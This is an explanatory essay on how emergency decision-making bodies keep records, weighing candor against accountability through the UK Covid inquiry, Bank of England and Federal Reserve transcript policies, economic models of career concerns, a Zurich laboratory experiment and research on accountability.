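# Candor and record-keeping in emergency decision-making: minutes, recordings, logs and sealed archives

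## Records of emergency meetings and the case against keeping them

In an emergency, a small group usually makes the decisions, such as a few ministers and scientists in a pandemic, a central bank's committee in a banking panic, or a president and a dozen advisers in a missile crisis. Such groups face pressure from laws, official codes and later inquiries to keep a record, meaning any lasting account of what they discussed and decided. Members often object that a record stops people from speaking frankly. An adviser who expects outsiders to read the advice may leave out the awkward part, and the group then decides with worse information. But without a record of what the group knew and why it acted, outsiders cannot check the decision and the group's successors cannot learn much from it.

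Scotland's response to Covid-19 is an example of what is lost when emergency meetings are not minuted. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, a report of the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, describes meetings informally called "Gold Command". The First Minister, Nicola Sturgeon, held them with senior colleagues and advisers from August 2020 until early 2022, usually the day before the Scottish Cabinet met, and nobody kept formal minutes. Sturgeon said this was because the meetings did not make decisions in the way the Cabinet did. But in June 2021 the Cabinet delegated decision-making powers to her for the summer recess, with the Gold group in support, and asked to be told only about decisions that departed materially from the agreed strategy. Even with legal power to demand documents and question witnesses, Hallett found it hard to establish what the meetings covered, who attended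 and why.

### Minutes, verbatim records, logs and sealed archives

Minutes are a note-taker's summary of a meeting. They usually record the decisions and the main reasons for them, often without naming the speakers. The terser they are, the more they leave out. *Response to the Call for Evidence* (2015), by the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a British pressure group, reprints some minutes from 2002 and 2003, when managers at England's education department were dealing with a school funding crisis. One entry sets out two ways of getting money to schools, notes a risk in each, and ends with "Discussion brought home the seriousness of the issue." It doesn't record who was worried or whether anyone argued for a different course.

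In *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* (2014), Kevin Warsh, a former member of the board of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the committee that sets UK interest rates. Its members agreed their minutes line by line. Warsh found the summaries of economic data accurate but thought they left too little room for the questions members had debated. He wanted the minutes to set out the rival explanations members had considered and how much weight they put on each.

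A verbatim record is an audio or video recording, or a word-for-word transcript. It keeps names, dissent and the order of the argument. A recording also keeps tone, which is one reason historians value the tapes President Kennedy secretly made of his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Readers can't learn much from either a recording or a transcript about what the speakers had read before the meeting, so Warsh wanted the Bank to publish its staff briefings alongside any transcript.

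A decision log is a timed account, written as events unfold, of what the group knew, which options it considered, what it decided, who decided and why. Its strength is that someone writing at noon can't mix in what the group learns at six, an easy mistake for a note-taker who drafts minutes three days later. A log leaves out tone and most of the argument, and its quality depends on who had time to write it.

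Private notes sometimes preserve details that official records leave out. The BBC's *The private notes and secret documents that tell the inside story* describes a notepad from March 2020 on which one man wrote "WE ARE NOT READY" and a colleague replaced the last two words with an expletive. Official minutes would not have included this exchange, which is good evidence of how alarmed the two of them were. Hallett also drew on handwritten notes of a Northern Ireland Executive meeting that month, at which ministers asked where the "centre" of decision-making was.

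A sealed archive keeps minutes, tapes or logs intact but closed to readers until a set date or event. Under the Presidential Records Act, for example, US archivists keep some White House papers closed for up to twelve years after a president leaves office.

### Creating, preserving and releasing

People arguing about records tend to conflate three choices: whether to create a record, whether to preserve it, and when and to whom to release it. Central banks have combined these choices in several ways. According to the Bank of England's *Transcripts of Monetary Policy Committee meetings* (2014), its staff were at that time recording the rate-setting meetings as a backup to their written notes and erasing the recordings once the minutes were published. The Federal Reserve kept its transcripts and published them after five years. The European Central Bank had settled on a delay of thirty years.

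Warsh treated these as separate choices and answered them differently for the two days of each meeting. Members tested hypotheses and changed their minds on the first day, then explained their positions in turn on the second. He recommended that the Bank publish transcripts of the second day after five to ten years and stop recording the first. The Independent reported that the Bank chose an eight-year delay, which put the first release in March 2023. The LSE, the London university whose research Warsh drew on, dates the new policy from March 2015.

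The candor objection is mainly an objection to releasing records, especially early. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information (2016) made one of the strongest statements of it. The UK government had appointed this panel to review its Freedom of Information Act, under which anyone may request recorded information from public bodies. The panel argued that people cannot deliberate frankly and imaginatively if the discussion might become public as soon as they reach a decision. Ministers would face criticism for rejecting official advice, and senior officials would have to defend in public a policy they had argued against in private. These harms arise only if outsiders see the record while the participants are still in office, so minutes sealed for thirty years would do little of this damage.

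Warsh wanted no recording of the first day, and his stated worry was that publication would chill the discussion. The Bank could have made the recording and sealed it, but the history he recounts helps explain why he opposed making one at all. In 1993 a congressional committee chairman got the Federal Reserve to acknowledge that it held transcripts of its meetings, and under pressure it agreed to publish them. In 2014 a committee of the British Parliament learned of the Bank's recordings and asked it to consider publishing them too. In both cases legislators sought a record once they knew it existed, and an adviser who has watched this happen may reasonably discount a promise of secrecy. The objection to creating a record is then a doubt about whether the rule on releasing it will hold, and evidence can bear on that doubt. If a discussion is recorded, its release date can later be brought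 forward or pushed back, but nobody can recover a discussion that went unrecorded.

People who accept some release still disagree about its timing. The Information Commissioner, the regulator who rules on refused requests, had advised that officials no longer need a "safe space" for deliberation once the government has decided. The 2016 panel thought this misunderstood what a safe space is for, and recommended changing the law so that a decision alone would not weaken the protection. In reply to similar complaints, the Campaign for Freedom of Information said that critics had misread the regulator. Advice kept some protection after a decision, since the regulator and the tribunals still asked whether disclosure would make officials record less in future. The Campaign added that senior politicians are themselves likely to make officials more guarded by announcing that everything becomes public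 after a decision. That seems right, and it applies to any body whose members are vague about their own release rules.

New Zealand's experience is some evidence against the panel's argument. Officials there customarily release policy advice once ministers have decided. According to Times Higher Education, a House of Commons committee reported in 1996 that this practice had made drafting more focused and had not caused the predicted damage to candor. But this is one committee's impression of ordinary policy work, and it may not apply in a crisis.

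### What a chilling effect would damage

The term "chilling effect" refers to people being less frank, or keeping less complete written records, because they expect others to read what is recorded. Robert Hazell, of the Constitution Unit at University College London, thought the term covered three separate things: declines in the thoroughness of official advice, the frankness of ministers' discussion, and the quality of the official record. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL*, from October 2015, records his view.

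The division matters because thin advice or guarded discussion makes the decision itself worse, while a thin record can leave the decision unaffected and harm only those who later need to understand it. One loss can also occur without the other. According to *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000*, by the law firm Kingsley Napley, Hazell's unit concluded from its interviews that freedom of information had not harmed the quality of advice, but that written records were sometimes less full and frank than the advice itself. If that is typical, officials kept giving advice as before but wrote less of it down.

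Hazell drew on about 100 interviews for a study of central government and 20 more for a related consultancy. Ministers strongly believed in a chilling effect. Officials were more measured and recognised that any particular piece of advice was unlikely to be requested. Hazell found no strong evidence that the Act had directly caused a chilling effect, and he pointed to other reasons for poor records, such as smaller budgets and the move to electronic files.

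The 2016 panel did not consider the low odds of disclosure decisive, because officials cannot know beforehand which papers someone will request. According to the panel's own figures, central government received more than 400,000 requests between 2005 and 2015 and invoked the exemptions for policy advice and ministerial business about 8,000 times. Only 213 of those refusals reached the Information Commissioner, who overturned 90 at least in part. These figures understate the risk somewhat because they exclude advice that departments released without contesting the request, but an official who wrote every memo in fear of publication was overreacting.

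The most direct test of the written record comes from Canada. In 2001, according to the Campaign for Freedom of Information, archivists at the National Archives compared government files from before and after the country's Access to Information Act of 1983. The files included minutes of a senior committee on fisheries, papers from two prime ministerial visits to Moscow, and the operational files of four central agencies. The archivists expected to find damage, but the quantity of records was stable and the narrative in them was as complete as before. Although the Campaign is an advocate and chose the study for that reason, the study is a before-and-after comparison, which the interviews are not. It bears on only one of Hazell's losses, that of the written record, because archivists cannot tell from complete minutes whether people at the meeting held back.

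### Who reads a record, and who needs one

People in a meeting may fear several different readers of its record, and a rule that keeps one out may not stop another. Rivals within the same government are often the closest at hand. Kenneth Clarke, a minister under John Major in the 1990s, wrote that the Cabinet leaked so badly that no minister wanted to raise serious business there. Lord O'Donnell, a former head of the civil service, said Tony Blair was sometimes reluctant to take matters to Cabinet because he expected them to become public very quickly. The Campaign for Freedom of Information cites both men to argue that leaks do more harm than lawful disclosure, because they come at the most sensitive moment and no regulator reviews them first. Colleagues can leak a meeting from memory, so abolishing the minutes would not have helped Clarke or Blair much.

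Journalists may report an option that someone only suggested as if it were settled policy. Courts and inquiries may look for negligence. An adversary state would want to know which threats the group took seriously and how far it was prepared to go, and that information can stay useful for years. Records of financial crises can stay sensitive for years too. In 2011 someone asked the Cabinet Office for the sequence of events around the nationalisation of the bank Bradford & Bingley in 2008. The Cabinet Office refused, and a tribunal upheld the refusal, chiefly because ministers might have to work through the same scenarios again. That reason for secrecy does not depend on anyone's frankness. Historians are usually the last to read the records, and most participants probably fear them least.

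Different uses of a record also have different requirements. The most urgent use is continuity, because the team arriving at six in the morning has to know what the night team decided and which options it ruled out. This requires a log within minutes but no outside readers, so the candor objection is weakest here. Accountability requires outside readers, though seldom on the same day, and learning requires a fuller account of the reasoning. Participants may also need the record for their legal defence, since a dated note of what they knew is often their best answer to a charge that they ignored a warning. Warsh made a similar point about central banks, arguing that four purposes (sound decisions, effective communication, accountability and history) conflict only if a central bank must achieve them all at once. Communication matters straight after a decision, accountability over some years,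 and history over decades.

### What an emergency changes

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary government. In an emergency there is less time to write, and talk moves to whatever channel is quickest. Martin Reynolds, who ran Boris Johnson's private office during the pandemic, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the pace of work and the shift to remote working had greatly increased the use of WhatsApp (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 30 October 2023*, 2023). He said that most of the messages he had seen were "ephemeral" and that decisions still went through the normal process. Even if he is right, somebody in a hurry has to judge which messages matter before anyone knows how events will turn out.

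Information is also less certain in an emergency, and the stakes are higher. Advisers have to offer guesses, worst cases and options that would look monstrous in a newspaper, and many of the guesses will be wrong. Warsh saw this problem in the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for unlikely disasters in the banking system. He noted that if its members do their jobs well, most of their greatest fears will never come true. Years later, a transcript of such a committee would read like a series of false alarms. He advised against publishing transcripts of its meetings for now and suggested that the Bank reconsider in three to five years.

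Later readers of an emergency record know the outcome, so they find it hard to avoid hindsight. That makes people more afraid of being on record, but it also makes a good record more valuable to them. Hallett concluded from the minutes of early 2020 that the Northern Ireland Executive's discussions of the virus had been cursory and superficial. The inquiry also had handwritten notes of at least one of those meetings. From brief minutes alone, it would have been hard to tell whether ministers had said little or the note-taker had left out much of what they said.

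## Why an adviser might hold back when a record will be read

Interviews like Hazell's show what officials believe about records. Economists have instead worked out how an adviser would behave if he or she cared mainly about looking competent, a motive they call career concerns. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, a study of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) define this motive broadly. A member may want a reputation for expertise because it could lead to a better job, or may simply enjoy having one, and the audience can include colleagues elsewhere in the Federal Reserve System, financial markets and politicians.

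In these models, a record gives advisers a reason to work harder, but also a reason to distort what they say.

### The discipline effect

The case for harder work comes from a 1999 model by the economist Bengt Holmström. Outsiders don't know how able an adviser is, so they judge by what he or she produces. Effort improves the product, which means that effort today pays off later as reputation. Hansen and colleagues give the condition for how much effort the adviser chooses, here in slightly simplified notation:

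g′(a) = Σ βˢ × hₑ / (hₜ + s × hₑ), summed over s = 1, 2, 3 and so on

On the left, a is the adviser's effort, g is the cost of that effort, and g′(a) is the cost of adding a little more. Because g′(a) rises with effort, a larger right-hand side means more effort. On the right, s counts the periods ahead in which a better reputation benefits the adviser. The discount factor β, a number between 0 and 1, is the value the adviser places on a benefit one period away relative to the same benefit now. The other two symbols measure precision, which is higher when information is less noisy. hₜ is the precision of what outsiders already know about the adviser's ability at time t, and hₑ is the precision with which the adviser's output reveals that ability.

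A record that names speakers raises hₑ, which raises every term in the sum. Raising hₑ from 1 to 4 increases the first fraction from 0.5 to 0.8 for a newcomer with hₜ = 1, but only from about 0.01 to 0.04 for a veteran with hₜ = 100, because outsiders already have a firm opinion of the veteran.

Hansen and colleagues conclude that transparency should affect newcomers more than veterans, and they used this prediction to study the Federal Reserve's transcripts. The formula supports the prediction for people with long-established reputations, but not for everyone. If outsiders know almost nothing about someone, even an unclear view of that person's output changes their opinion a lot, so a clearer view adds little.

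People may prepare more carefully when they know their advice will be recorded, which economists call the discipline effect. On an interest-rate committee, this preparation is mostly reading and analysis in the weeks between meetings. People who treat every record as harmful to good advice tend to forget this effect.

### Conformity and showing off

A record can also affect the content of the advice. As Hansen and colleagues recount, David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein showed in 1990 that people who are unsure of their own ability tend to herd, because they want to avoid being the only one who was wrong. On a committee, they go along with what the others seem to think. Models in which people know their own ability, by Canice Prendergast and Lars Stole in 1996 and by Gilat Levy in 2004, predict the opposite. In these models, someone who knows that his information is poor has a reason to do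 something unexpected in order to look clever.

Transparency generally strengthens whichever tendency is already present. Visser and Swank found in 2007 that it increases conformity on committees whose members don't know their own ability. In the same year, Levy found that members who do know their ability take contrarian positions more often when outsiders can see those positions. A transcript full of disagreement is therefore weak evidence of candor, since some of the dissent may be meant to impress readers.

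In Prat's model in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (2005), letting outsiders see the consequences of an expert's action helps, but letting them see the action itself can do harm.

His numerical example is abstract, but it can be applied to a banking crisis. Suppose a troubled bank is equally likely to need a secret loan or to recover without one, in which case a loan would waste public money. Half of all advisers are good. A good adviser always recognises a bank that needs the loan, but guesses when the bank doesn't need it. A bad adviser always guesses. An adviser who privately concludes that the bank needs the loan therefore has a 3 in 5 chance of being good, while one who concludes that it doesn't has a 1 in 3 chance.

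Now suppose the public sees both the advice and the outcome. If the bank needed the loan, an adviser who recommended it has a 2 in 3 chance of being good, and one who opposed it cannot be good. If the bank didn't need the loan, the adviser's chance of being good stays at 1 in 2, whatever the advice was. Recommending the loan never looks worse than opposing it and sometimes looks much better, so an adviser who privately thinks the bank will recover recommends the loan anyway. Once every adviser does this, the advice is right half the time, and the public cannot tell good advisers from bad ones.

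If the public sees only whether the episode ended well, it raises its estimate of the adviser to 3 in 5 after a good result and lowers it to 1 in 3 after a bad one. The adviser then does best to follow his or her private reading, and the advice is right 5 times in 8.

Publication does this damage only when one kind of advice sounds much smarter than the other. If a good adviser could also recognise the healthy bank at least three times in four, advisers would stay honest even if their advice were published, and the public would gain the extra information. Prat's result therefore applies only in particular situations. An emergency may well be one of them, because an adviser who foresees disaster can easily sound better informed than one who says the danger will probably pass.

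According to the paper, once an adviser has spoken honestly, the public always gains by reading the advice, and it tends to gain most when the adviser would not have been honest without a promise of secrecy. The temptation to break the promise is therefore greatest in those cases, which helps explain why sealed records sometimes open early.

The risk that advice will turn out badly in public view keeps an adviser from simply giving the answer that sounds clever. Prat infers that nobody should reveal an action before its consequences are visible. He notes that even Sweden, which has one of the strongest freedom of information laws, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government implements it. On this reasoning, the UK's 2016 commission was partly right in its dispute with the Information Commissioner. The moment of decision is a poor time to stop protecting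 advice, because nobody yet knows whether the advice was good.

### An illustration of release delay

The models above ask what outsiders see. A release delay changes when they see it, and a simple inequality, with invented numbers, shows how that might matter. Let B be the benefit an adviser expects from speaking frankly, such as a better decision on something he or she cares about. Let C be the reputational cost if outsiders read the remark at once, measured in the same units. β is again the discount factor, now per year, and T is the release delay in years. The adviser speaks if

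B > C × βᵀ

In this example, speaking has a benefit of B = 0.10, release of the record causes the adviser a harm of C = 0.20, and the adviser discounts future harm by a factor of β = 0.9 per year. With immediate release, the harm is twice the benefit, so the adviser stays silent. A 5-year delay reduces the discounted harm to 0.118, which still exceeds the benefit. A 12-year delay reduces it to 0.056, and the adviser speaks. The delay must be longer than about 6.6 years for the benefit to exceed the harm.

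That figure is very sensitive to β. An adviser with a β of 0.97, perhaps someone of 35 who expects to work in the field for decades, would face a discounted harm of 0.139 under the 12-year delay and would still say nothing. This adviser would need a delay of nearly 23 years before speaking up. The same rule can therefore make older advisers more candid without changing what younger ones are willing to say.

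The inequality treats the release date as certain, although a sealed record may open early. It also assumes that the harm from disclosure only shrinks with time, whereas hindsight can increase it. It omits the credit an adviser earns when a warning proves right and the embarrassment of a transcript showing that he or she raised no objection. Colleagues hear the remark immediately, so a long delay before release does not protect an adviser who mainly fears the boss or a leak.

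A thirty-year delay in opening a record protects candor partly because the record will come too late to affect most of the advisers' careers. But the delay also weakens the discipline effect, because advisers have less reason to prepare carefully for a reader so far in the future.

### A laboratory test

These effects are hard to isolate in real committees because outsiders cannot observe members' ability or what they privately knew. Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, therefore simulated a small committee in a Zurich laboratory, with 132 students playing 20 rounds each.

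Each group had two voters and an observer. A coin toss picked either a blue jar or a red jar, and the voters had to work out which. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed, meaning they received a ball that always matched the jar's color. The others received a ball drawn at random from the jar, which matched 55% of the time. Voters knew whether they were well informed. They indicated a color to each other in a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The group chose red only if both voted red, so blue was the status quo.

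The observer then learned the jar's true color and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. The voters' pay depended only on that estimate, not on whether the group decided correctly, so their only incentive was to appear well informed.

Fehrler and Hughes ran the game in three versions. Under secrecy, the observer saw only the group's decision. Under what they called mild transparency, the observer also saw how each person voted. Under full transparency, the observer could also follow the straw poll and chat in real time.

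| What the observer saw | Wrong decisions, blue jar | Wrong decisions, red jar | Wrong decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

The overall difference between secrecy and full transparency is about six percentage points, with a standard error of roughly three points on each figure, so it could be chance. The word "kills" in the title is too strong for that. The evidence for a change in the kind of mistake is much stronger. Watched committees rarely abandoned the status quo wrongly, but when they should have abandoned it, they failed to do so about half the time.

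In some groups, one voter was well informed and knew the answer for certain, while the other had a ball of the wrong color. These groups never made a mistake under secrecy, but under full transparency they got it wrong 44.8% of the time when the jar was red.

The chat explains much of this. Under secrecy, 91.5% of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and almost none lied. Under full transparency, only about half said anything about this. Most of those claimed to be well informed, and 51.4% of these claims were false, so voters had little reason to trust them. Voters also had a reason not to give way, because switching sides between the straw poll and the vote showed the observer that their first answer had been a guess. When a partner had the other color and claimed to know better, poorly informed voters always gave way under secrecy, but fewer than half did under full transparency.

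The watched voters lost the ability to back down, and a large part of a meeting's purpose is to let people do that. This effect is not quite the same as the conformity in Prat's model. Warsh wanted to protect something close to this ability at the Bank of England when he advised against recording the day on which members tested hypotheses and changed their minds.

In the middle version of the game, the votes were published but the discussion stayed secret. Fehrler and Hughes expected from their theory that this would do no harm, since members could still be honest with each other in private. But error rates were about the same as under full transparency, because 19.2% of well-informed voters lied to their partner about the color of their ball. The observers graded each person's vote and largely ignored the group's decision, so a well-informed voter lost nothing when a partner voted wrongly.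 Many committees compromise by publishing attributed votes and sealing the discussion. This result suggests that doing so may protect less candor than it appears to, at least where members compete with each other for credit.

People were also more honest than the theory predicted. No poorly informed voter should have switched sides under full transparency, but 30.8% did. Switching cost them little, about 0.65 Swiss francs for those who deferred to a partner claiming to know better, but they had nothing to gain from a correct decision.

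In terms of the inequality above, the experiment had a release delay of zero and voters gained nothing material from speaking frankly, which is close to a worst case for candor. Voters also had nothing to prepare, so the discipline effect could not appear. The theory also depends on its setup. Fehrler and Hughes point out that if members could talk but didn't know their own ability, as Visser and Swank assumed, transparency would do at least as well as secrecy in their setting.

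A principal who dreads wrongly leaving the status quo might still prefer the watched committee. A bias toward doing nothing is a safeguard when a group is deciding whether to launch missiles, but it could do great harm in the first weeks of an epidemic.

### Answering for the reasoning

Economists mostly model a reader who judges how clever the adviser is. Psychologists have studied readers who judge how the adviser reached a conclusion, and their findings are more encouraging. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large experimental literature on people who expect to justify their judgments to someone else, and examined when this expectation reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse.

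When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest course is to adopt that opinion, which saves them the work of forming one. When they don't know, and have not yet committed themselves, they have to imagine a critic's objections and deal with them in advance, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* summarizes the earlier findings as showing that accountability reduced bias only when people felt it before they did the task.

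It also matters whether people must answer for how they decided or for the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) compared experiments on each kind of accountability. Participants who answered for the process gave better-calibrated probabilities, searched for information more thoroughly and were less inclined to keep investing in a failing course because they had already spent so much on it. One explanation is that the stress of being judged on a result that is partly luck tends to make people rigid, while those who expect a fair hearing for a defensible method are freer to think.

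Answering for results also has advantages. Patil and colleagues cite work in which it helped on tasks that required judging a situation as a whole, and it can push people to look for methods outside the rulebook. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, a 2017 forecasting study, found that forecasters who answered for both process and results were more accurate than those who answered for process alone, and shared knowledge better than those who answered for results alone.

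The laboratory findings may overstate the benefits of process accountability. Patil and colleagues point out that most experiments did not tell participants what the evaluator considered a good method, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually know exactly which procedures their organization approves of, and can protect themselves by following them. The experiments also tended to give participants who answered for process a respectful interview, while some of those who answered for results got only a bonus scheme.

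*Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with staff from several advertising agencies, also found that accountability could lead managers to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to over the most accurate information. Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed the field in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*. They found that accountability had many desirable effects, but cautioned that the results don't always apply to public administration.

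The economists and the psychologists both warn that an adviser can guess in advance what the reader will consider a good answer. Prat's adviser recommends the loan because a good adviser would be expected to, and Tetlock's subjects drift toward the opinion of an audience whose views they know. Prat would show outsiders the consequences and sometimes hide the advice, while the psychologists would have people answer for their reasoning and worry less about results. These remedies conflict less than they seem to, because Prat's adviser gives a one-word recommendation without reasons, so the reader can judge it only by how clever it sounds.

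If a record will ask for reasons, participants should know this before the discussion starts, because asking them after the decision encourages them to defend it. The reviewer should be someone whose views on the question they can't guess, which rules out a minister who wants a particular answer. The wording of the request also matters. Patil and colleagues think small changes, such as replacing "justify/defend your views" with "help us to understand why you see things as you do," can alter how people respond.

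Recording reasons can also become a formality. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers warned that process rules for judging intelligence analysts can become ritual, with analysts putting their effort into persuading superiors that they have been rigorous. They can easily fill a box marked "alternatives considered" with alternatives that nobody took seriously. Checking some of the recorded judgments against what later happened would make that harder to get away with, and would add the attention to results that helped the forecasters in 2017.

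### Where emergencies depart from the models

In the career-concerns models, advisers care about their reputation and little else. In a severe emergency, real advisers may care far more about the outcome, which could include their own survival. B would then be very large, and an adviser might speak frankly no matter who will read the record. This is the best reason to doubt that the Zurich results apply to a missile crisis. It is weaker in a slow emergency such as a pandemic, where the same people meet for months and begin to think about a later inquiry.

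The discipline effect depends on having time to prepare. A central banker has weeks between meetings and can use them to read up, knowing that a transcript will appear one day. An adviser whom the prime minister's office telephones at midnight has no time to do this. The prospect of a record can still improve the plans and exercises that people complete beforehand, but it can do little for the analysis on the night.

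The models also consider only an adviser's reputation for competence, leaving out the fear of moral condemnation and of legal liability. An official who suggests letting one region go without ventilators so that another can have them may expect outsiders to find the suggestion monstrous, however competent it is. Both fears can outlast a career, so discounting over a working life may understate how long they keep someone quiet.

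Time pressure complicates the psychological findings as well. Preemptive self-criticism takes effort, and Tetlock and Mellers note that intelligence agencies must balance timeliness against accuracy. They also argue that when the evidence is ambiguous, no form of accountability can eliminate errors; it only changes which errors people make. If analysts expect punishment for missing a threat, they will report more threats that don't exist. The students in Zurich, who were watched by someone who rewarded them for seeming well informed, also made different mistakes, though it is less clear that they made more of them.

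The assumption least likely to hold in an emergency is that readers eventually find out who was right. The observer in the laboratory always learned the color of the jar, but if a government closes the schools and the epidemic fades, nobody can be sure what would have happened had they stayed open. Prat's advisers give the clever-sounding answer when they don't expect events to expose them, and an adviser who calls for drastic action to prevent a disaster is seldom exposed if the disaster doesn't come. Publishing that advice soon afterwards would reward the people who had sounded most alarmed and teach the next advisers to sound alarmed too.

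## What changed when the Federal Reserve learned its meetings were transcribed

In 1993 the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, went through something like the Zurich experiment, though with much slower publication. The committee has seats for seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and twelve presidents of regional Reserve Banks. All of them speak at its eight meetings a year, but only twelve vote. Until that October, most members believed that staff erased the tapes of their meetings once the minutes were out. They then learned that staff had kept typed transcripts going back 17 years, and the committee soon agreed to publish them after a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare how the same people talked before and after they knew that outsiders would read their words.

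### How the transcripts came to light

Todd (2016), in *A Corollary of Accountability*, a history from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, traces the transcripts to an earlier fight over secrecy. Until 1976 the committee produced a "memorandum of discussion", a narrative of each meeting that could run to 100 pages, and released it after five years. A law student sued for quicker access. Arthur Burns, then the chairman, feared that keeping the memorandum would attract more lawsuits, and he persuaded the committee to abolish it. He also told staff to keep the transcripts they typed from the tapes, in case they later had to write the missing memoranda. Stephen Axilrod, the top staff member on monetary policy until 1986, said he had tried to get permission to destroy the transcripts, but nobody would give it after the scandal over President Nixon's tapes.

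In 1993 Henry Gonzalez, who chaired the House banking committee, wanted the Federal Reserve to videotape its meetings and release the tapes after 60 days. On 13 October Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, told the committee that releasing a tape or transcript would make the meetings "nearly unproductive" (Greenspan, 1993). He said members would stop trying out new ideas, would be unable to discuss information that foreign central banks had given them in confidence, and would avoid any view that might unsettle the markets. He thought a delay would reduce this last problem but not remove it. Hansen and colleagues quote another of his warnings to the committee, that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

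Much of Greenspan's warning was about markets, but the committee later adopted a five-year delay in publishing transcripts, and a remark that old can hardly move a market. The delay therefore tested only a mild version of what he feared. The main reason left for members to hold back was their reputation.

On a conference call two days after his testimony, Greenspan told the members about the transcripts. He said he had found out about a year earlier and had assumed that everyone knew, but at least some of the regional presidents did not. Accounts differ on what the Federal Reserve then told Congress. The Texas Observer (1994) reported that none of the officials who testified on 19 October disclosed the transcripts. But in the testimony that Todd reprints, Greenspan said that staff prepared an unedited transcript and kept it under lock and key. He did not say that the files went back 17 years,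 and when a congressman asked about the erased tapes, he mentioned only "rough notes".

The committee had few options by November. The National Archives had serious reservations about letting it destroy the transcripts, and Gonzalez could subpoena them. Several members thought a three-year delay in releasing them would be enough. Greenspan and others preferred five years, mainly because they thought it was the longest delay the Justice Department would defend against a freedom of information request. The five-year rule was therefore based on a legal judgment, not on how long advisers need protection to speak frankly.

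The committee also discussed turning off the tape recorder. Greenspan said it was the wrong time, and early in 1995 the committee formally extended the five-year rule to future meetings. It released each calendar year's transcripts together, so the wait for some was closer to six years.

Lawrence Lindsey, one of the governors, called it "tragic" that the rules could change after people had spoken. The tape of the October call stayed secret for an even shorter time. In January 1994, three months after the call, the Federal Reserve let congressional staff listen to it, hoping to disprove Gonzalez's charge that officials had conspired to mislead Congress. Edward Boehne, the president of the Philadelphia Reserve Bank, later said the recording had been useful for that reason.

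### Longer speeches and fewer questions

Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after for the 19 members who were serving when the news broke. They looked separately at the two main parts of each meeting. In the first, members give their views on the economy, which they have had weeks to prepare. In the second, the chairman proposes a policy and the others respond, so they have to improvise more.

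| Change per member after November 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −15.7% |
| Questions | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29.4% |
| Numbers quoted | +53.2% | +44.6% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke for longer but less often, and they asked each other fewer questions. They seem to have moved from conversation toward prepared speeches. Todd says that even a casual reader of the transcripts will notice many members becoming more formal.

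Some of the change may come from how the transcripts were edited. According to the Federal Reserve's web page *Federal Open Market Committee Transcripts*, staff lightly edited the speakers' words from the 1994 meetings onward. If they removed brief interruptions, the counts of statements and questions would fall even if nobody behaved differently. But light editing could hardly make members' contributions 30% longer.

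Other things changed at about the same time. In February 1994 the committee began announcing changes in interest rates immediately instead of weeks later. President Clinton also appointed governors with more academic backgrounds. Hansen and colleagues counted only people who were already members, so the new governors can't explain the figures in the table directly, but their arrival could have changed how the existing members talked. For reasons like these, Hansen and colleagues treat the averages as a description and test the theory with a different comparison.

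### Newcomers and veterans

To see whether newcomers reacted most, as career-concerns models predict, Hansen and colleagues compared members with different amounts of experience in the Federal Reserve System, using this equation:

y = member's usual level + level at that meeting + η × experience + φ × experience × after

Here y is a measured outcome, such as the number of questions a member asked at a meeting. Experience is in years, and "after" is 1 from November 1993 and 0 before. The first two terms account for differences in how much each member usually talks and how lively each meeting was for everyone. η is the effect of another year's experience before members knew about the transcripts, and φ is how much that effect changed once they knew. A recession or a new editing style that affected all members equally would not alter φ.

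In the policy discussion, newcomers cut back by about half a question and about 1.6 statements more per meeting than colleagues with 20 years' more experience did. The figure for questions is φ, which was 0.026 per year of experience, multiplied by 20.

To compare what members talked about, the researchers used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It found 40 groups in the transcripts, with obvious themes such as inflation or trade, and estimated how much of each person's speech belonged to each. The model assumes that

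probability of a word = Σ (share of the speech on a topic × probability of the word within that topic)

with the sum running over all the topics. Suppose a speech is 70% about inflation and 30% about trade. If "price" makes up 5% of the words in the inflation topic and 1% of those in the trade topic, it should make up 3.8% of the speech. The program works backward from the words people used to the topics and shares that best explain them.

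After 1993, newcomers quoted about four more numbers per meeting, relative to veterans, in the prepared discussion of the economy. The earlier average was about eight. They also raised topics their colleagues were not discussing. Hansen and colleagues see this as the discipline effect, meaning that newcomers prepared more. In the policy discussion, newcomers kept to a narrower range of topics and became about three percentage points less likely, relative to veterans, to use the language of someone who disagrees with the chairman. Hansen and colleagues see this as conformity.

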